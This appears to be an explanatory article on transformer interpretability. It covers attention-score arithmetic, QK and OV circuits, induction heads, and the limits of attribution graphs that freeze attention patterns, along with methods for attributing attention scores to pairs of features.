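# Why attention patterns are hard to explain: query-key circuits and what frozen-attention analyses miss

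## How an attention head decides where to look

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, while the rest of the model processes each position separately. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that position and the ones before it. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, determine how much information the head takes from each position.

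Attention patterns are easy to record, and researchers were plotting them within a couple of years of the transformer's invention in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, recounts the dispute that followed about whether these plots explain anything. A pattern records only an outcome. It may show that a model drew heavily on an earlier "Sally" when predicting the word after "Aunt", without showing which properties of the two words made that weight large. Finding those properties requires the arithmetic that turns vectors into weights, which is short enough to give in full.

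### From vectors to weights

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is, at any depth, the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. The model alternates between MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers and attention layers. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream.

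Call the position that receives information i, the query position, and a position it might draw on j, the key position. Write x_i and x_j for the residual stream at each. The head multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query vector, and multiplies x_j by W_K to get a key vector and by W_V to get a value vector. Queries and keys serve only for comparison, and the value is what moves. The comparison is a dot product, which gives the attention score:

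s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / sqrt(d_head), where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps scores from growing just because the vectors are long. A function called the softmax then turns the scores for one query position into the attention pattern:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ik) over all positions k up to i)

Finally the head adds up what it takes from each position and writes the total to the residual stream at i:

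output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_O is a fourth learned matrix, which maps values back to the size of the residual stream. (Models also rescale the residual stream before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues point out that all of this except one scaling factor per position folds into the neighbouring weights, so the formulas survive.)

The matrices form two pairs with separate functions. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what an attended position contributes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. This separation limits what a head can do. Suppose one head in a model with a single attention layer raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Because nothing in the head ties "in"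 to "mind", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

### What kind of function the score is

The score is bilinear. With x_i held fixed it is a linear function of x_j, and with x_j held fixed it is a linear function of x_i. Since the residual stream is a sum of parts, the score therefore splits into a sum as well, with one term for every pairing of a part on the query side with a part on the key side. If x_i = a + b and x_j = c + d, then, leaving out the scaling factor,

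s_ij = a^T W_QK c + a^T W_QK d + b^T W_QK c + b^T W_QK d

and no other terms arise. This identity underlies most attempts to explain attention. It is also where the difficulty starts, because the number of terms is a product: a hundred parts on each side make ten thousand pairs. And no part has a meaning for the head by itself. The property "this word is a name" at the key position may raise the score for one query, lower it for another and do nothing for a third.

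The shapes of W_Q and W_K also limit what a head can compare. Each matrix has d_head rows and d_model columns, where d_model is the length of the residual stream, so their product W_QK is a d_model by d_model matrix whose rank, the number of independent directions it uses, is at most d_head. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads with d_head = 64, which makes d_model 768, so each W_QK has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. The head's score is therefore a sum of at most 64 elementary comparisons, each of which measures x_i along one direction, measures x_j along another, and multiplies the two numbers. Any part of x_i or x_j outside those directions has no effect on the score. Sixty-four comparisons are a lot to interpret one by one, and there is no guarantee that any of them corresponds to something a person would recognise.

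Word order has to enter somewhere. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. A common alternative is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which leaves the residual stream alone and acts on queries and keys. It splits each of these vectors into pairs of coordinates and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Turning a query and a key through the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between their positions affects the score:

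s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j / sqrt(d_head)

where R_(j−i) is the rotation for that distance. In effect the head has a different W_QK for every distance. The score stays bilinear at any given distance, but, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note, it now depends on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

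### The competition among positions

The softmax makes the weights for each query position sum to one, so a key position can gain weight only if others lose it. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik), so adding 10 to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Suppose a head at the final "Aunt" can attend to only three earlier tokens, "Sally", "visiting" and "sad". In this invented scoring, each token gets 1 from miscellaneous pairings, and "Sally" gets 3 more because its residual stream contains a component meaning "the token before this one was Aunt", which matches a component for "Aunt" on the query side.

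| Case | Scores (Sally, visiting, sad) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| With the matching component | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 |
| Without it | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| With it, and a strong rival | 4, 1, 4 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 |

The matching component supplies three quarters of the score on "Sally", but this share understates its effect. It supplies all of the head's preference for "Sally", since the remaining 1 is common to every position and cancels. In the last row, "Sally" and its score are unchanged, but its weight has dropped by nearly half because "sad" now scores as high. An itemised account of the score on "Sally" would be the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of explaining scores, because why a head attended to one position may depend on why it did not attend to the others.

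Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in this situation attend to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, so the head contributes almost nothing. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) classified heads by the kind of position they favour most. In several models with between 410 million and roughly a billion active parameters, at least 70 percent of heads favoured the first token. A large weight on the first token therefore often means that nothing matched, and is a poor guide to what the model is using.

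### Induction: a key that another head wrote

In the example, "Sally" carried a component indicating that "Aunt" came before it. That component isn't in the embedding of "Sally", so an earlier part of the model must have added it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Their account is still the standard example of an explained attention pattern.

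A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends at each position to the token just before and copies information about it forward. A head in the second layer, the induction head, then compares its query with keys that contain this copied information. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and let M be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the preceding token, the residual stream at j after the first layer is roughly e_j + M e_(j−1). Put this into the induction head's score and, among other terms, one gets

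e_i^T W_QK M e_(j−1)

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix W_QK M gives large values when the two tokens are the same, the score is highest where the preceding token matches the current one. At the second "Aunt", the score is highest at "Sally". The induction head's OV circuit then copies "Sally", raising its probability as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. In Q-composition and V-composition, the output goes into the queries and values, respectively.

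A standard one-layer model cannot do this because its keys depend only on the token at each position, so the key at "Sally" has no information about "Aunt". The previous-token head's attention pattern is misleading on its own, because it shows that the head attends one step back but not that the induction head depends entirely on that head.

Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. They ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also computed the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices, since positive eigenvalues suggest that a matrix matches or copies like with like. The eigenvalues were strongly positive for the induction heads' QK and OV circuits. This evidence is only suggestive, because a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some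 tokens. The team later found a bug in their measurement of composition. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which the two-head account leaves out.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the idea to larger models. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises that token's probability. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it. This gave heads information about the previous token without a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise got little better at prediction over the course of a long text, now improved much as deeper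 models do. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally improve so little because their keys lack information about the previous token.

Their larger claim, that induction heads account for most of what models learn from context, has needed revising. The evidence for it was causal in small models but correlational in large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separate induction heads from function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function-vector heads does more damage to learning from a few worked examples, while removing induction heads does more damage to predicting tokens late in a text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found induction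 heads that copy whole words or concepts alongside those that copy single tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

The basic behaviour persists in newer models. In each model tested, Xu found a group of three to six heads that induction depends on. Xu set the output of those heads to zero and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which got only 1 to 5 percent of the random-token test right with every head in place and so had little performance to lose.

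In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds position vectors to its embeddings, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another route to the same pattern. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" back to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. In this version the earlier head feeds the query, and the key at "Sally" doesn't need to record which token came before it. Both routes put the weight on "Sally", so the induction head's attention pattern alone doesn't show which one the model used.

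### A pattern with a complete explanation

Much smaller models are the best place to find a case with almost nothing left unexplained. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all possible inputs.

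In such a model the QK circuit fits in a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible query number and a column for each key number. Gross and colleagues broke the table into rank-one pieces ordered by size. The largest piece was about 620 times the size of the next. Its query side was practically constant, so the number at the query position doesn't matter, and its key side rose steadily with the number. On average the score went up by 1.236 for each step up in the key number. By the ratio rule for the softmax, a number therefore gets exp(1.236), or about 3.44, times the weight of the number just below it. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. Removing the position-dependent part of the scores did not change accuracy, so word order plays no part.

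This is the whole mechanism, and we can use it to predict how the model handles inputs where several numbers are close to the largest. Given 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets a weight of 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 0.53, and the three 40s together get 0.47. If the largest number leads by five, its weight is nearly 500 times the next largest number's weight.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much their explanation leaves out. They used it to construct proofs that accuracy cannot fall below some level, always assuming the worst about the parts they had not explained. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs establishes the true accuracy. A proof that splits the model into its circuits guarantees 95 percent with about one four-millionth of the computation. Proofs that use even less computation guarantee about 70 percent, or 67.5 percent when a low-rank approximation replaces the table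 of scores. So the simple account of the QK circuit weakens the guarantee only slightly by itself. But when they simplified further, by approximating each of the matrices behind the table separately and assuming that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, even though the actual errors were tiny.

This model is easy to analyze for three reasons, none of which holds for larger models. It has one layer, so the head reads token embeddings directly, with nothing added to the keys by earlier layers. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, so a person can look at every entry in the table; a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce 2.5 billion entries. And the tokens are numbers and the task is about their size, so we know in advance which properties the head needs to compare.

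### Finding the parts to compare

In a language model, researchers have to discover which properties the residual stream represents. In a deep model, the residual stream at "Sally" may be a single vector that combines the information that the token is a first name, that it follows "Aunt", that it refers to a relative the speaker likes, and much else. Individual coordinates of that vector do not correspond to such properties, and individual neurons in MLP layers usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that each represent one recognisable property of the text.

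The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where the d's are the feature directions, b is a constant vector and the f's say how active each feature is. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Some error always remains. A transcoder is a close relative with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, again by way of a few active features, so it can stand in for the layer. An SAE describes a state of the model, and a transcoder imitates a step of its computation.

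Because the attention score is bilinear, substituting an SAE's sums for x_i and x_j in principle splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for the constants and the errors. Ameisen and colleagues, however, used transcoders to trace computations through Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder reads and writes at a single position, so their analysis still relies on the model's own attention heads to move information between positions, with the attention patterns frozen at the values they took on the prompt.

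## Attribution graphs with frozen attention: what they leave out

An attribution graph diagrams a model's computation on a single prompt. Most of its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each node contributed to later features and to the prediction. The method, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, takes every attention pattern as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why.

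### Building the graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with 10 million for a small 18-layer research model. Swapping the MLP layers for the transcoder gives a replacement model. They tested the 18-layer model's replacement on prompts that the original got right without being very confident, and its top prediction matched the original's on about half of them.

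That is too low to explain any particular output, so they correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant (an "error node" in the graph). They also record every attention pattern and every normalisation factor, the number that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it, and hold those constant too. By construction, the corrected replacement exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt, but it may still compute it differently.

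The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that a feature's input must pass before the feature becomes active. The input itself is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge. Take a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i. Let f_s be how active s is, d_s the direction it writes and r_t the direction t reads. Leaving out the constant normalisation factors,

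edge from s to t = f_s w_st

w_st = r_t^T d_s (only if i = j) + sum over heads of A_ij r_t^T W_OV d_s + paths through several heads in turn

A path through two heads multiplies two attention weights and two OV matrices, and longer paths multiply more of each. The edge sums the contributions of all paths between the two features, across every head in every layer between them.

This formula shows why attention is frozen. A_ij depends on the residual stream at i, at j and at every competing position. If it could vary, the weight of the edge from s would depend on s itself and on everything else in the prompt, and there would be several defensible ways to divide the credit. With A_ij fixed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, so there is no need to choose between ways of dividing the credit. Ameisen and colleagues present this as the first half of a two-step plan that goes back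 to Elhage and colleagues, which is to explain what the model does given its attention patterns and then explain the patterns.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

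### The term that freezing drops

Suppose the residual stream changes slightly, by dx_j at each position j. By the product rule, the head's output at i changes by

sum over j of A_ij W_OV dx_j + sum over j of dA_ij W_OV x_j

The first term is the change in what the head carries, with its attention held still. The second is the change in where it attends. Differentiating the softmax gives

dA_ij = A_ij (ds_ij − sum over k of A_ik ds_ik)

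ds_ij = (dx_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK dx_j) / sqrt(d_head)

A position gains attention weight only if the change in its score is greater than the weighted average of the changes in all the scores. Freezing attention sets every weight change dA_ij to zero, which keeps the term for changes in the value vectors and discards the term for changes in attention.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. The changes in weight always add up to zero, so the second term vanishes if every attended position would contribute the same vector. The term is also small when the head puts nearly all its weight on one position, because A_ij (1 − A_ij) is then close to zero. It is large when the head divides its attention between positions that carry different information and a small change in scores determines which one gets most of the weight.

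Freezing attention affects query-side and key-side features unequally. A feature at the key position j appears in both terms, since it can attract attention and can also be part of what the head copies. A feature at the query position i appears in the first term only through whatever weight the head gives to position i. Its effect on what the head copies from other positions is entirely in the second term. A frozen graph therefore has no edge showing how features caused a head to attend to an earlier token.

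In the invented Aunt Sally scores from the previous section, removing the matching component lowers the weight on "Sally" from 0.91 to 0.33, which cuts the "Sally" information the head delivers by 63 percent. The frozen graph keeps the weight at 0.91, so it includes only the loss of whatever the component itself contributed to the copied vector, which may be nothing.

Adding the second term back would only partly fix this. The derivative formula predicts a fall of 0.91 × 0.09 × 3, or about 0.25, but the true fall is 0.58. The softmax is nearly flat where one position dominates and gets steeper as that position's lead shrinks, so a formula for small changes underestimates the effect of removing a whole component.

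### Two prompts where the graph misses the point

Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in their own results. On the real Aunt Sally prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit (the model's score for that word as the next token). In other words, the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. No edge represents the interesting fact, which is that the earlier "Sally" came after "Aunt" and the current token is also "Aunt". They concede that this could be a step backwards, since Elhage and colleagues had already explained the same behaviour in much smaller models in 2021.

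The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph's main path starts from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", and another path runs directly from the token "B". Both paths show only that Haiku answers B because of something at option B. The graph doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945 as the right year, which is the whole difficulty of the question.

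The researchers investigated this prompt by hand and found three features that appear to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers guessed that the model copies "B" onto the tokens of its option, marks 1945 as correct, and then attends from the final position to the marked option to retrieve its letter. They also considered that the model may tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use it to attend directly to the letter. The graph could not distinguish these accounts because they differ in why heads attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues later explained the attention on both prompts, at least in part, by breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

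Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they suspect that prompts of this kind are common. A milder version of the problem appears in one of their successful examples. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph links each of the last three words to its initial, but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns, an effect the graph cannot represent.

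### Which heads carried an edge

The graphs also leave out which heads carried each edge, an omission that Kamath and colleagues separate from the first. Since w_st is a sum over heads and paths, a value near zero could even come from two large contributions with opposite signs.

Separating the sum into individual routes after the fact is hard because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing a layer can pass through any one head or stay where it is, which gives 13 options. Over five layers, that makes 13^5, or 371,293 routes, before counting the different tokens it might pass through. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders do not remove the problem.

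We first have to find out which heads carried the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally", which the graph leaves out. Each head has its own W_QK and its own scores, so without knowing the heads, we don't know which scores to explain.

### Where frozen graphs succeed

Many questions about a model do not depend on how its heads choose which positions to attend to. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph has a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about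 Oakland changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

Attention has to carry information about Dallas to the end of the sentence. But the question was whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step or has memorised the answer, and a graph that takes that transfer as given can still help answer it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model. The same kind of swap changed its top prediction from "Austin" (44 percent) to "Sacramento" (30 percent).

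A rhyming example gave a more surprising result. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. A graph with no real connection to the model would probably not have led the researchers to that token.

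These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on prompts where attention was not central. Freezing attention doesn't explain all the failures on the other three quarters, because the graphs have other weaknesses. On some prompts, error nodes supply so much of the computation that tracing it back ends at them.

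The interventions also test less than they might seem to. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run, so changing a feature could not redirect a head. They also point out that with attention frozen, an intervention is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge, since both measure much the same linear effect. Tests of indirect effects are more informative. For example, if the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A should also weaken C and change the output.

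### What the validation figures measure

For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's values for how much each feature influences the others, including through indirect routes. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which downstream features change most when a feature is removed.

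They also perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For the largest transcoder, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 across the kinds of perturbation they tried. The size of the change matched less well, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These errors compound, and after several layers the size of the replacement's response can be badly wrong.

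Neither result measures how much error freezing attention introduces. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models, they froze the attention patterns in the original as well, so attention could not change in either. The remaining disagreement has other sources, such as the transcoder's errors and the fixed normalisation factors, which they suspect cause much of the mismatch in size. The agreement could well have been lower if attention in the original had been free to respond. Making the same intervention with and without frozen attention, and comparing the results, would isolate the effect.

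*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) includes a comparison of this sort for a different technique, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a small subspace of a model's activations so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the prediction. On two grammatical tasks, freezing attention removed a median of 57 to 72 percent of this effect, depending on the model. One task used words such as "any" that usually need a negation nearby, and the other used sentences like "what did she buy", where the object has moved to the front. On the other tasks, the loss was 19 to 30 percent.

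These percentages do not carry over directly to attribution graphs. In the same work, more than half of the total DAS effect is an excess that the network does not itself produce, and roughly half of that excess runs through attention. Some of what freezing removed was therefore an artefact of the training. The variation between tasks is probably the safer lesson, since it fits the case studies, where freezing removes little of the answer on some prompts and most of it on others.

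*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used model weights to pick out SAE features that should attract attention from later tokens in Gemma and Llama models. Setting such a feature to zero changed the attention its token received 9 to 37 times as much as zeroing a comparison feature of equal strength on the same prompt. The changes were small, around a thousandth of a head's total attention weight, partly because they are averages over dozens of later tokens, and the feature's token may have been irrelevant to most of them. Still, some features evidently do influence attention, and a frozen graph would assign all of that influence a value of zero.

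### Why there is no graph for all prompts at once

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a fixed wiring diagram, in which the weight between each pair of features is the same on every prompt. This is partly possible for two features at the same position, because the term r_t^T d_s depends only on the transcoder's learned directions.

For features at different positions, every term contains an attention weight, which the head recomputes for each text. We can calculate r_t^T W_OV d_s for a given head without a prompt, and might find, for example, that when the head attends to "Sally", it strongly promotes saying "Sally". But this only shows what would happen if the head attended there, and a useful wiring diagram also needs to show when it does. If information passes through several heads in turn, the connection depends on where each of them attends. Without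 an account of the QK circuits, the diagram is missing the connections between tokens.

The same-position weights also have a problem, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so pairs that are never active together can have large weights between them that have no effect in practice. Reweighting by how often two features are active together removes many of these, but again covers only the same-position part. The approach worked best on two-digit addition. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. For instance, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes features for sums ending in 5. These connections run within a single position, so they don't involve attention to other tokens.

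### Frozen attention in later work

The convention of freezing attention has spread with the software. Hanna and colleagues built it into circuit-tracer, their open-source library for making attribution graphs. They warn that the resulting circuits "often fail to capture features relevant to attention", and list attribution from attention patterns among possible additions. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports that more than 7,000 graphs had been made through the public website Neuronpedia. By then, other groups had reproduced many of the original findings, but nobody had yet used an open model to reproduce the extension that accounts for attention.

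Most work from 2026 keeps attention frozen. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to select "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". They state that their edge values are exact only given the model's attention patterns. Features for the planned word were active before the models produced the article, and removing them made the models worse at producing "an", so the frozen-attention graphs had again identified features that affect the output.

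Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, also treat attention as constant. They built graphs that explain the output of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations, and compared them with graphs for the next token. Removing features found only in the next-token graphs changed the generated token in 92 to 100 percent of cases. A graph with frozen attention can evidently find features that strongly affect the output, but this test does not show whether it missed others that act through attention.

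Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to models that process images, still with frozen attention patterns. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) freeze the patterns in Gemma-3-4B, which reads images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for part of FLUX.1, an image generator. It leaves decomposing attention patterns into feature-level causes to future work, describing this as a separate and harder problem.

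## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To explain why information moved from "Sally" to the end of the sentence, we need to know which heads carried it and why those heads attended to "Sally". In July 2025, four months after the original attribution graphs, Kamath and colleagues published methods for finding both. QK attribution expresses an attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and head loadings divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carried it. The researchers used the two together on a few prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the Aunt Sally and multiple-choice prompts on which the frozen graphs had failed.

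### Splitting one score

Take one head, a query position i and a key position j. An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of active features, a constant and an error:

x_i = sum over p of f_p d_p + b + e_i

x_j = sum over q of g_q d_q + b + e_j

Here f_p is how active feature p is at the query position, g_q is how active feature q is at the key position, the d's are feature directions, b is the SAE's constant (its bias) and the e's are whatever the SAE failed to capture. Putting both sums into the formula for the score, and again leaving out the scaling factor, gives

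s_ij = sum over p and q of f_p g_q (d_p^T W_QK d_q) + terms containing b or an e

The terms add up exactly to the score because they include the errors. If the model rescales the residual stream before the head reads it, the calculation treats that rescaling as fixed. The researcher then lists the terms by size, with descriptions of the query-side and key-side features next to each other.

The number in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the SAE's directions, so it is the same for every prompt. The pairs that matter still vary between prompts, because a pair contributes only when both features are active.

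If 60 features are active at each position, the list for one head and one pair of positions has 3,600 feature pairs, or 3,844 terms counting a constant and an error on each side. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, which makes 756,000 feature pairs per head. Adding up all the pairs that share a feature shortens the list, but the totals don't show which features matched each other.

So the method is only practical if a few terms dominate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, from a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The paper used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose single set of features describes several layers at once, and found that interactions between features were sparse. In one example, one pair of features interacted far more strongly than any other pair active at the two positions.

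### What the constants contribute

The same work helps to make sense of the terms that contain a constant. It computes the average activation at each position in the text, and trains the crosscoder on the difference from that average. Write m_i for the average and u_i for what is specific to this text, so that x_i = m_i + u_i. The score then has four parts:

| Part of the score | What it captures |
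|---|---|
| m_i^T W_QK m_j (mean query, mean key) | The head's default preference by position, such as for the last few tokens |
| m_i^T W_QK u_j (mean query, specific key) | Tokens that attract the head whatever the query is |
| u_i^T W_QK m_j (specific query, mean key) | Queries that raise scores in general |
| u_i^T W_QK u_j (specific query, specific key) | Particular combinations of query and key |

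The third part has little effect in practice because it tends to be nearly uniform across key positions, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of the softmax.

An SAE's constant b plays a similar role to an average for each position. If we set aside normalisation and rotary embeddings, the term f_p d_p^T W_QK b does not depend on the key position j, so it shifts every key's score by the same amount and cancels exactly in the softmax. Even if it were the largest term, it would not explain why the head attended to one position over another. A term that pairs the query-side constant with a key-side feature does vary with j. It represents a bias toward certain tokens that doesn't depend on the query, and several heads in Haiku have one.

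Researchers were already attributing attention scores to pairs of features before 2025. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) split scores this way in a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did the same in GPT-2 Small. One head in that study attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias term. The paper also described the basic procedure, which is to trace an output back with attention fixed, pick out the attention that mattered, split its score into feature pairs, and trace those features back in turn. Kamath and colleagues applied this approach to a much larger model and added a systematic way to find the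 heads worth explaining.

### Finding the heads that carried an edge

In a transcoder graph, an edge may cross many layers and combine hundreds of thousands of routes through different heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses just one attention layer, so each route along it passes through at most one head, though several heads in that layer may contribute to the same edge.

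For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, the loading of head h is

loading of h = f_s f_t A_ij (d_t^T W_OV d_s)

with A_ij and W_OV taken from head h. The head delivers f_s A_ij W_OV d_s from the source feature to position i. The dot product with d_t measures how far this points in the target's direction, and f_t weights the result by how active the target is. Adding up the loadings gives the part of the edge that attention carried. The rest goes through the MLP layer or stays in the residual stream. A layer with 12 heads has 12 loadings per edge, which is few enough to read.

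The loading still takes A_ij as given. To explain an edge between two tokens, one finds the heads with the largest loadings and then reads their QK attributions at those two positions.

A drawback of using SAEs is that, unlike transcoders, they do not replace the MLP layers. The nonlinear MLPs stay in the path, so influence through them is no longer linear. Edges through the MLPs are gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change on this prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

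They also tried two alternatives that limit each edge to single heads. One replaces attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features are carried by combinations of heads. The other adds SAE features for each attention layer's output to a transcoder graph. With both, approximation errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. They considered nonlinear MLP edges a smaller problem.

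### Induction in a larger model

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries information from the earlier "Sally" to the features for saying "Sally" at the final "Aunt". These heads' attention scores combine a preference for names of any kind with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. This matching is looser than induction in the two-layer models, where the score depended on whether the token before the attended one matched the current token. GPT-2 Small is closer to the two-layer models. On a text about the "WebM" video format, Ge and colleagues found that an induction head attends from a later "Web" to the earlier "M" mainly because a "Web" feature interacts with a feature for "the previous token was Web".

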